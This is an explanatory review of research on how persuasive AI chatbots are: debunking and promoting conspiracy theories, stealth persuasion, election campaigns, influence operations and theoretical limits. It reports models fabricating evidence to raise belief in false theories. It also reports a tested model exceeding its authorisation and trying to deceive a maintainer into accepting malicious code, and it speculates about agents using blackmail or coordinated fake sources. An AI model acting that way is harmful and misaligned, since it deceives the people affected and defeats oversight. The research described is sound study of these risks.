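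The studies by Matz and colleagues did compare like with like, but they used written messages, which a writer can tailor only by knowing about the reader in advance. In a conversation, people reveal what they think, and even an AI with no personal data can respond to it. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this explanation. In its experiments, 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election described a claim, and an AI replied to it. Also tailoring the AI's arguments to the participant's values made no significant difference.

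Tailoring also helps only if different people respond to different arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues think the small effect they found means that people mostly respond to the same ones, at least on political issues. But their AI had only a few survey answers to work with. An assistant that has followed someone's work, health and relationships for a year would have far more information, and these experiments don't show how persuasive it could be.

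### Persuading without a plan

A skilled persuader might work out what a listener knows and wants, then choose what to say accordingly. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and desires theory of mind. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, persuades this way.

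In one persuasion game, a listener chooses between three proposals, such as three policies on AI. Each proposal has a known effect on safety, speed of development and public trust, but the listener is missing four of these nine facts. Suppose the persuader wants the listener to choose proposal A, but the listener initially prefers C. The persuader might succeed by revealing that A speeds up development, which the listener wants, and that C makes AI less safe. If the persuader also reveals how good B is, the listener will choose B. The persuader therefore has to choose which facts to reveal based on what the listener knows and values.

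The persuader could see this information about the listener in half the games and had to ask for it in the other half. The listener was first a programmed bot that responded only to relevant facts, then a person with assigned values, and finally a person with their own values. The table gives the share of games in which the listener chose the persuader's proposal.

| Listener | o3, had to ask | Humans, had to ask | o3, could see | Humans, could see |
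|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to get information by questioning the bot, it did no better than chance, which the researchers put at 10%. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts, including ones that hurt its case. When it had to question people with assigned values instead, o3 asked fewer than one question every two games but still persuaded about half of them, partly because they volunteered what they wanted. These people's choices were never worse for them than the choices the bot would have made given the same facts, and were better in 19% of games, so o3 did not win by exploiting their mistakes.

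This fits the finding that claims matter more than personalisation. An AI can apparently persuade people by presenting a lot of relevant material, without working out which part they need to hear. But the game also shows that knowing about the listener can help a lot when the right facts differ from person to person. Showing o3 what the bot knew and wanted raised its success rate from 6% to 65%.

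The evidence covers only one model, and newer models have long since surpassed it. Its failure with the bot might also reflect poor planning or record-keeping rather than difficulty understanding minds. There were also few games with people, and the 94% comes from only 18 of them, after the researchers discarded more than half of the games in that experiment, mostly because listeners' first choices did not match their stated values.

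### The 2024 debunking study and its correction

If AI persuades by supplying claims, true positions ought to have an advantage, since there is usually more and better evidence for them. People are also less gullible than many assume, and generally respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. The 2024 experiments by Costello and colleagues, in which a chatbot talked people out of conspiracy theories, gave some reason to hope that truth has this advantage. But the chatbot argued only against the theories, so the experiments couldn't show whether it would have been just as good at promoting them.

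Their analysis also contained errors, which they reported themselves. By mid-June 2026, *Science* had issued an expression of concern, a notice that alerts readers to a problem while the journal looks into it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had not screened participants quite as the article described, and a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset.

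Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data on 29 September 2026 as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. With participants screened consistently, 748 remain in the first study and 1,346 in the second. The dialogues still reduce conspiracy beliefs by about 20%, and the reduction is still present after two months. The 2024 article's percentage-point estimates come from the older analysis and may differ slightly from the corrected ones.

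Other experiments support the main result. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result twice (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the debunking conversation with 1,297 people, and the effect survived most of the changes.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

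Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued either for the theory or against it. In every study but the third, the chatbot was allowed to invent evidence. The researchers also had an AI check the theories, and it classed 91% as false.

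The table shows how much belief changed during the conversation. There was no comparison group, but in the 2024 experiments belief hardly changed among people who discussed something else.

| Chatbot | Belief after it argued for | Belief after it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
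| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, its effect on belief did not differ significantly between arguing for a conspiracy theory and arguing against it. Removing its safeguards made no significant difference, because the standard version already tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

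Listeners did not seem to notice that they were getting worse information. In the first study, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as slightly stronger than those against (4.1 and 3.8 out of 5) and felt that they had learned more from them. Their trust in AI also rose more after hearing the arguments for the theories. The researchers suggest that people responded better to a chatbot that agreed with something they already half believed. A chatbot's manner may also affect trust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when it was badly wrong.

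Truth did have an advantage in the largest changes of mind. In the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory more often raised belief modestly, while arguing against it led a smaller number of people to abandon it almost completely.

Corrections also worked. After the chatbot had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had probably misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who worried about chemicals from aircraft finished at 10%. But conditions were close to ideal, because the correction came immediately and the second chatbot had the full transcript and the first one's instructions. People misled by a chatbot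 at home will rarely get a correction like this.

### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third study, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It remained about as good at reducing belief, but its ability to increase belief fell by roughly two thirds. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it made no real attempt, and often argued against the theory once it began listing accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When it did promote the theory, the effect was 64% as large as without the instruction.

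The researchers did not preregister this study, and they compared it with earlier studies whose participants were about ten years older on average. But if the new participants had simply been harder to persuade, the arguments against conspiracy theories should also have been less effective, and they were not.

The difference in subject explains much of the apparent conflict between this result and the finding that inaccurate claims added no persuasive power in politics. A persuader can find plenty of accurate things to say on either side of a dispute about tax or housing, and so has little need to lie. Someone arguing that astronauts never landed on the Moon will run out of accurate material much sooner.

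Some of the effect remained, though, because accurate facts can mislead. A chatbot can mention a suspicious coincidence and leave out its innocent explanation, a tactic researchers call paltering. In the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations where its claims were most accurate, promoting a theory still raised belief by 11.5 points. Checking claims one by one would not catch this, since each could be correct while the conclusion was false.

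Models that lied more were not reliably more persuasive. When promoting conspiracy theories, Gemini 3 Pro made false claims about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but raised belief in them less.

Some models may not need the instruction. The fourth study also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which, like the other models, was allowed to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14 points among people who were meant to hear the case for their theory. The researchers assigned models at random, so the contrast with Claude, Gemini and Grok is due to the models, not their audiences. A developer can evidently build a powerful model that resists such requests, but three of the four companies had not done so with the models in the study. Further training can also remove a model's tendency to refuse, as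 it did in the version of GPT-4o without safeguards.

### What people would pass on

In the fourth study, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The truth had a clear advantage on this measure. After a chatbot argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. When Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the share who would post in support rose by less than 9 points, which was not statistically significant, and Gemini's effect was even smaller.

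People who come to believe a false claim may still not share it, because they worry about their reputation if it turns out to be false. If so, a chatbot that promotes conspiracy theories could change many minds without producing many new advocates. But the researchers measured only what participants said they would share in hypothetical posts, because they thought it unethical to have people publish conspiracy theories.

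## Does AI persuasion work outside experiments?

There is little evidence so far that AI has changed many people's views outside experiments. When researchers gave people a chatbot that quietly argued against one of their views for eight weeks, their attitudes barely changed. Election campaigns and covert influence operations have used AI without any clear success. The biggest obstacle seems to be getting people to talk to the AI at all, although this matters less for an assistant they already use every day.

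### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

The best evidence comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), a preregistered field experiment that followed people's ordinary chatbot use rather than a single survey session. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group had a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the participant's original view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group had an unmodified chatbot. The third group also had an unmodified chatbot, and then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their minds.

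Eight weeks of stealthy argument by a chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's attitudes vary around the average. If ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, the stealthy chatbot would have moved people by less than 1 point and the open conversation by 9. On a question with only two possible answers, Kalla estimates the effects at 1 and 21 percentage points.

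The most likely reason for the gap is that the two groups heard very different amounts of argument. An open conversation stays on its subject. The stealthy chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, and someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may go weeks without mentioning economic policy. The 0.034 average includes people who never raised the topic. If only one person in ten raised it, and the chatbot moved those people as much as an open conversation would have, the average would be 0.036, close to the reported figure. A chatbot that argued with everyone and hardly moved them could produce the same average. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this kind of chatbot has little overall effect, but quiet arguments may still work on the people who encounter them.

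Timing probably widened the gap too, because the open conversation came at the end and its effect had less time to fade.

The small effect is also hard to distinguish from zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two such groups has a margin of error of roughly ±0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's initial views would narrow that margin, but an effect of 0.034 is still near the limit of what an experiment of this size can detect. An effect as large as the open conversation's would have been easy to detect.

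Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

### From ability to influence

A persuader's overall influence depends on how many people it can reach, how many of them will talk, how far a conversation moves them and how much of the change lasts:

average lasting change = share reached × share who talk × effect per conversation × share that persists

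Most persuasion experiments measure only the last two, because they pay people to take part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, also measured willingness to talk. They bought an ad on Meta that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. The ad reached 8,253 people and led to 102 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. In 73 of those, the user wrote at least two.

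This is the origin of the claim that only 73 of about 8,000 people agreed to discuss politics with an AI. The number is right, but the wording implies that everyone else refused. Some wrote one message and stopped, and most of the rest probably scrolled past without considering the offer, as people do with most advertisements.

A rough calculation shows how much this step matters. The 73 conversations represent an uptake of about 0.9%. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with expert persuaders, the AI's effect was 12.9 points and later faded to 1.9. Averaged over everyone who saw the invitation, that gives:

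at first: 0.9% × 12.9 = 0.12 points

after the effect has faded: 0.9% × 1.9 = 0.02 points

These numbers come from different studies, so the result is an illustration, not an estimate. The uptake figure comes from Americans who saw an online advertisement, while the effect comes from British volunteers who typically talked for 14 minutes. Someone who writes two messages to earn a dollar hears much less argument, but a campaign with a better offer might attract more people.

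Making the AI twice as persuasive would double both results, and so would getting 1.8% of people to talk to it instead of 0.9%. But the share of people who talk to it has far more room to grow, because it could in principle rise a hundredfold, while an effect of 12.9 points on a 100-point scale could not.

Chen and colleagues also estimated that AI persuasion would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the price of finding people to talk to the chatbot, compared with $100 for video advertisements on YouTube. Simon cites the comparison as evidence that persuasion has become extremely cheap, but it depends heavily on how much of each effect is assumed to last outside a survey. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer,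 1%, and assumed that a chatbot would keep 100% of its effect. With the median answer, the advertisements would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

In Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments, newer chatbots than the ones in that study were more persuasive than advertisements. This should lower the cost per persuaded voter, but it doesn't give people a new reason to answer.

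### Campaigns in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters during the midterm elections in the United States. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, published a few days before the vote, describes how a campaign loaded a chatbot with approved material and told it how to engage people. The chatbot could then hold thousands of text conversations a day, record what voters cared about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia, was "personally pretty against AI" but used it in the hope of making voters feel that someone was listening.

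According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters targeted, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. An hour-long conversation may include only a few messages with long gaps between them, and the figures don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

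Voters who ignore such a message may still form an opinion of the campaign that sent it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research forces people to see the message and so leaves out whether they regard the practice as legitimate. They ran an experiment in the United States and Britain on the penalties campaigns can face for trying to persuade people and for using AI to do it. If 98% of recipients don't reply, slight irritation among them could outweigh a large effect on the few who do.

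Campaigns spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI, according to a figure Tadepalli cites. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, but they lost heavily and did worse than expected in key races, where polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that effective AI messaging should have caused a late swing towards Republicans that the polls partly missed, so the polls would have underestimated Republicans instead.

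That is reasonable evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a small one. Many things can move voters late in a campaign, polls have errors, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. In any case, an advertisement made with AI cannot answer a voter's objections, whereas AI's clearest advantage in experiments has been in conversation.

Chen and colleagues cite a 2018 review of 49 field experiments, co-written by Kalla, which found that ordinary campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. The absence of a visible swing from AI may therefore reflect how hard it is to persuade voters by any method, rather than a weakness specific to AI.

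### Covert influence operations

In a covert influence operation, people try to shape opinion while hiding who they are. They can post wherever people already read, without needing voters to accept an invitation from a campaign. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operators in Russia, China and Iran who used ChatGPT this way. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation has spread. A score that low means an operation hasn't gained a real following. Because nobody else was replying, many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

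However, OpenAI can only report the operations it catches, and the most skilful operators may be the hardest to catch. The first report also dates from a time when AI was no more persuasive than people. Tadepalli's more recent example is several hundred fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind, which is plausible, but nobody measured whether they did.

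The use of AI for persuasion is spreading. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of its own research, lists recent reports of extremist groups that used AI to expand recruitment and of influence operations that used it to produce material quickly in many languages. AISI cautions that these examples do not show how effective the influence is. The 112 cases collected for *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), 71 of which had broadly political themes, likewise show what people make with AI but not how many people believed it.

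Low response rates offer much less protection when a persuader needs to convince only one person, especially someone whose job is to read messages from strangers. AISI describes a test in the summer of 2026 in which a model went beyond what its testers had authorised while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Among other things, it tried to deceive the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code.

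### Why experiments may exaggerate

Simon argues that making a persuasive case is easy compared with getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they have already formed is harder still. These difficulties would limit good uses of AI as well as bad ones. For example, a chatbot that can talk people out of conspiracy theories helps only those willing to discuss them with it.

Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have already agreed to pay attention to a long, information-filled conversation, whereas a canvasser has to get a voter's attention before the voter shuts the door. Participants also treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default, and their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly.

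The advertisement, the campaign texts and Kalla's experiment give good support to the argument about attention. The argument about weakly held views is less certain, because a chatbot changed many conspiracy believers' minds. The American election experiment fits Tadepalli's account better, since committed supporters of Harris and Trump moved only a few points.

Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports Brendan Nyhan's observation that new communication technologies have repeatedly caused similar alarm, and that many of the fears proved exaggerated. This is another good reason to ask for evidence before accepting the worst forecasts, though earlier technologies could not answer each person's objections individually.

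### Close elections

Even a tiny average effect could matter when an election is close. Chen and colleagues calculated that if their paid advertisement reached 130 million American adults, it would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, which is very few across the whole country. At the same rates, an advertisement that reached 3 million people in one state would yield about 1,300 votes, more than the 537 by which George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, in 2000.

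The "votes" in this calculation are changes of opinion on a policy, which the researchers assumed would last and carry over to voting. But people often keep voting for the same party after changing their mind about one issue. Opposing campaigns can also buy the same technology, so their efforts may largely cancel out unless one side has much better access to it.

### Assistants that people already use

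A company that runs a popular assistant already has an audience, but people usually come to the assistant for things other than politics. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes the persuasion researcher Jacob Teeny on how a chatbot might steer an ordinary conversation towards politics. In his example, someone asks about dinner and the chatbot mentions that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite.

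*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used 7,500 conversations in which scripted users asked the same questions and differed only in the political identity they revealed. The assistants behaved very differently from one another on contested subjects such as abortion and Catalan independence. Their answers also depended on the user and changed between versions. A company could therefore change its assistant's political slant without notice, and users who compared their answers might not realise it had changed. The audit measured only what the assistants wrote, so it cannot show whether the answers changed anyone's views.

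Kalla's experiment is the most direct test of this worry, and its result is reassuring. The chatbot had access to its users for eight weeks but had almost no effect on them. However, it discussed its topic only when the topic came up. A more aggressive chatbot could introduce the topic itself, as in Teeny's example, although users might then notice and stop trusting it.

People may also be easier to steer when they don't care much about the outcome. Huxiu describes an experiment in which an AI quietly promoted one of two books, and 68% of people chose it. If the books were otherwise equally attractive, about half would have chosen it anyway, so the promotion swayed roughly 18 people in 100. Choosing a book is very different from holding a political conviction, but people ask assistants for many recommendations.

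A slanted assistant could lean the same way on many issues, such as tax, housing and energy. If it moved support by 1 percentage point on each of twenty issues, few users would notice a change in their own views, but a party that gained a point on every issue might win more votes. Kalla tested only one policy, so this remains possible. But the assistant would have to argue much more often, which would give users and auditors more chances to detect the pattern.

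*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* extends the idea to future systems that could reach a person through their allies and social media as well as directly. A person might then be unable to avoid AI influence even by refusing to use a chatbot. This is a forecast, and the low response rates of today's campaigns are weak evidence against it because these future systems would not need anyone to reply.

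### Effects too slow or scattered to see

Small changes spread across millions of people would not show up in election results or in reports on influence operations. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* cites many studies in which repetition had powerful effects on audiences, and more recent research that supports a long-term media influence on attitudes and behaviour. One of the studies it cites, by Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof, examined a decades-long boycott of *The Sun*, a newspaper hostile to the European Union, in the Liverpool area. It found that attitudes to the EU there became more favourable than they would otherwise have been. Without the boycott, researchers would have found it very hard to separate the newspaper's influence from its readers' existing opinions.

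AI might have a similar slow effect. If the shift in Kalla's experiment had continued to grow at the same rate, it would have reached 0.22 standard deviations after a year, more than half the effect of the open conversation. But it might equally have levelled off within weeks, as people forgot the arguments or heard others. AI could also change, even more slowly, the standards by which people judge an argument, which a survey about one policy would not detect.

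A lack of visible effects can never count against this reply, so those who believe in large hidden effects need positive evidence. Random assignment can provide it, because a comparison group reveals changes that don't show up in national polls. The same experiment with ten times as many people would have a margin of error about a third as large, and could follow several policies for a year or more.

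## How much more persuasive could future systems become?

Future AI systems will probably be more persuasive than today's, but no experiment suggests that they could talk most people into almost anything. Better arguments in a single conversation may add little, because people can only read so much. Long relationships and coordinated influence from many sources could add more, though researchers have barely tested either. Economists have proved a limit on how much anyone can persuade a perfectly rational listener, but the limit depends on conditions that a very capable AI could undermine.

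### Two meanings of superhuman persuasion

Chatbots have already achieved "superhuman persuasion" in text conversations, in the weaker sense that they persuade better on average than the best humans. In *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?*, Hackenburg (2026) used the phrase in this sense for a talk that previewed the contest with the debaters. The AI research newsletter *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) likewise reported the result under the headline "Superpersuasion".

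The stronger sense is the ability to convince most people of almost anything. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the fear that manipulation systems might "reliably override human judgment and values".

The closest thing to evidence for this ability is that the AI changed the minds of 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy. But the debaters had picked policies they expected to argue well, so those policies are a poor sample of "almost any belief", and most of the effect faded within months. To test the stronger claim, researchers would have to include beliefs that seem absurd or require personal sacrifice, and check much later how many people still acted on them.

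Even a large improvement on today's systems would leave a wide gap between the two abilities. If an AI moved people by 26 points, twice the effect in the contest, someone who began at 5 on the 100-point scale would typically end at 31 and still be opposed.

### Reasons to expect more

Future systems could become more persuasive by writing many candidate messages and sending only the best. In an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, choosing among at least 12 drafts of each reply made open models 2.3 points more persuasive. More drafts would help, but with diminishing returns. If the drafts' effects follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical draft, compared with 3.2 for the best of 1,000 and 4.9 for the best of a million. A thousand drafts would therefore only double the gain from 12, and a million would triple it.

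Better predictions of which messages will work could matter more than extra drafts. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, the psychologist Tom Stafford cites research by Broockman and colleagues in which political professionals were bad at predicting which messages would persuade the public. A system that could predict this well would have an advantage over human campaigns. In *slightly super persuasion will do*, an online discussion, one suggestion is that an AI could simulate a listener, try different approaches on the simulation and use whatever succeeds.

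The simulation would have to respond as the real person would, and building one would take data on what has changed people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues kept most of their transcripts private partly because someone could use them, together with the measured effects, to train persuasive models. A company with a popular assistant could gather far more such data from ordinary use.

An AI that has known someone for years might also earn their trust. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, describes a woman in a café talking to an old friend, a chatbot that comforted her when she lost her job and reminds her of her worth when she doubts herself. Klenk argues that memory, voice and images strengthen the impression of dealing with a person, even for users who know they are talking to an AI. *Artificial Influence* (2023) predicts that ongoing relationships with humanlike systems will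 make those systems more persuasive.

We can learn little from experiments with strangers about how persuasive a familiar AI could be, because an old friend has trust and time as well as information. Bengio and colleagues report research suggesting that people who interact with AI for longer, and in more personal ways, are more likely to find it persuasive. Causation may partly run the other way, since people who find a chatbot convincing have more reason to keep talking to it.

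Researchers also don't know how the effects of repeated conversations add up. The shifts are very unlikely to simply accumulate, because the AI would run out of new arguments and the listener would hear other views. If they did accumulate, and each conversation left the 1.9 points that remained months after the contest, a weekly conversation would move someone by 99 points in a year, almost the whole length of the scale. The total might level off at 3 points or at 30, and existing experiments can't determine which.

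Voice and video seem less promising than many people expect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent large studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and in which video conversations were no more persuasive when the persuader listened attentively and without judgment. Voice and video may help an AI mainly indirectly, if a familiar face and voice make people want to come back.

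AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as talk, could use methods unavailable to a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent could research its target, contact third parties, send gifts or resort to blackmail. It could also recruit people to help it. One contributor to *slightly super persuasion will do* imagines a likeable but not especially clever AI that wins the loyalty of several talented humans. Many agents working together could surround someone with the same message.

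The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the word "hypersuasion" for AI influence that is relentless, cheap, always available and tailored to each person. Floridi expects it to be far more powerful than earlier forms of persuasion, while others think AI will add little to existing methods of mass persuasion. An average persuader that never tires and can talk to everyone at once might have more influence than a brilliant one with only a few hours a day. AI is already cheap and always available. The evidence that tailoring makes it more persuasive is much weaker, at least in short political conversations, and the effects of relentless persuasion remain almost untested.

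### Reasons to expect a ceiling

The AI's main advantage over the debaters was that it supplied more claims, and that advantage will be hard to extend. It already writes about 1,900 words in a 14-minute conversation. Adults read 240 words a minute by a common estimate, so reading those words takes about eight minutes, and the person also has to think and type.

Each additional claim also appears to add less than the one before. Slowing the AI from 37 claims to 12 reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. The researchers found that persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each tripling adds about the same amount. If that pattern held, gaining another 4 points would take about 110 claims in a 14-minute conversation, or one every seven or eight seconds. That would be nearly 6,000 words, which would take about 24 minutes to read. This is a rough extrapolation,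 and a better system might choose stronger claims instead of more of them.

So far, though, skill seems to matter surprisingly little in these conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation between persuaders in the same human group was only about 0.7 points, and the AI's lead vanished when it was limited to human speed. Larger models have brought only modest gains. But if a new system found a method that no human uses, the narrow range of human results would be a poor guide to its limits.

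People's wariness is another obstacle. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are good at deciding whom to trust and what to believe, and that almost all attempts at mass persuasion fail. UNE's announcement of a lecture by Mercier, also titled *Not Born Yesterday*, gives Nazi propaganda and American presidential campaigns as examples of such failures. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people are discriminating, but doubts that this makes successful deception rare.

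Mercier's examples are strong evidence against the idea that a clever broadcast could convert a population. They are less relevant to an AI that answers each person's objections, or to an assistant that its users no longer regard as a stranger. The participants in the contest were also poor at spotting false claims. People might become warier as they learn what AI can do. In the debates studied in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026), people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved were more critical of the arguments.

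Stafford thinks the facts limit how persuasive AI can become. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford argues that AI has no magic words and has to use evidence and argument, as humans do. In a later commentary, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, Stafford adds that what anyone can be persuaded of ultimately depends on "what can reasonably be claimed about reality".

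This limit is tight for matters that people can check for themselves, but much looser for politics, where both sides have plenty of facts to use. In the contest, the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the differences in persuasive effect between groups, while the number of all claims, true or false, accounted for 89%. The real limit therefore seems to be what listeners find plausible, which can include false claims.

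Stafford replies that people will stop trusting models that lie, and that they will usually hear the other side. Both would help, but people will only lose trust in a model if they discover its lies, and they may not hear the other side if they get most of their information from one assistant.

### A limit for rational listeners

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how much a speaker can gain from persuading a listener who reasons perfectly, using Bayes' rule to revise probabilities when new evidence arrives.

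In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order and what to ask expert witnesses. The judge knows how the investigation works, and the prosecutor must report its result honestly.

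Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, because 30% is below 50%. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions for 30% of defendants. But the prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation, one that flags every guilty defendant and also 3 in 7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
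|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Judge's belief in guilt | 50% | 0% | |

Half of the flagged defendants are guilty, so a flag raises the judge's belief in a defendant's guilt to exactly 50%, just enough to convict. The judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions. If the prosecutor flagged any more innocent people, a flag would leave the judge's belief below 50%, and the judge would convict no one.

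Although the prosecutor has doubled the number of convictions, the judge's average belief is the same as before:

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%

If a listener updates correctly, no evidence can be expected to change their belief on average. A listener who expected the evidence to raise their belief on average should have raised it already. A speaker can therefore influence how a rational listener's possible beliefs are spread around the starting point, but cannot move their average.

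A simple ceiling follows. If a share of listeners ends up at or above the belief needed for action, that share multiplied by the belief needed cannot exceed the average, so:

largest share convinced = starting belief ÷ belief needed

For the judge, this is 30% ÷ 50% = 60%, which the prosecutor's design achieves. Suppose someone hears many claims, each with a 1% chance of being true, and acts only on those that reach 50%. That person will act on at most 2% of the claims, however clever the speaker.

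The ability to lie would not help either. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a speaker who can hide or distort the results can never gain more than one who must report them honestly, because a rational listener allows for possible deceit.

Real listeners fall well short of this standard. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o could raise people's belief in a theory about as much as it could lower it. If participants had known that the chatbot would make the strongest case it could for its assigned side, and had updated correctly, their beliefs should not have changed on average. They seem to have treated a good case as a sign of truth, without allowing for how easily the chatbot could make one for anything.

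### How a better persuader could get around the limit

A judge is protected partly by knowing how the prosecutor chose the evidence. By law, American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, and drug companies must submit a trial's design to the regulator before it begins. A chatbot's users usually see neither its instructions nor the drafts and facts it left out. The better a system becomes at finding the most convincing true facts, the less its users can infer from them about the rest of the evidence, and the more they need to discount them.

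Coordinated agents can also hide where evidence comes from. Suppose the judge starts at 30% and hears a witness whose testimony doubles the odds of guilt. The probability should rise to 46%, which is too low to convict. If three independent witnesses say the same thing, it should rise to 77%. But if one AI controls all three and would have made them agree anyway, their testimony is worth no more than one witness's. A judge who believes they are independent will convict on evidence that should have led to acquittal.

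Sometimes the listener is safer because the speaker doesn't know them well. Suppose only 25% of defendants are guilty and the judge knows this, but the prosecutor still believes the figure is 30% and flags 3 in 7 of the innocent. A flag now raises the judge's belief to only 44%, and the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor in *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) doesn't know the true share of guilty defendants, only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. The true share could be 20%, if skilful prosecutors won all those convictions and half of the convicted were innocent, or 40%, if every investigation revealed the truth. An assistant that remembers years of conversations would know much better what its user believes and how much evidence they need.

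The limit also applies only to persuasion through information. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the speaker cannot pay the listener or change what the listener stands to gain, so the limit does not apply to gifts or threats. It might not apply to affection either, because someone who agrees with a companion chatbot to avoid disappointing it has a new reason to agree, even if they have learned nothing about the question.

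The judge can also consider the evidence for as long as necessary, whereas participants in the contest got a long answer almost as soon as they sent a message. They could have taken longer to reply, but checking dozens of claims properly would take hours. A second AI could do some of the checking if it were independent of the first and the listener had good reason to trust it.

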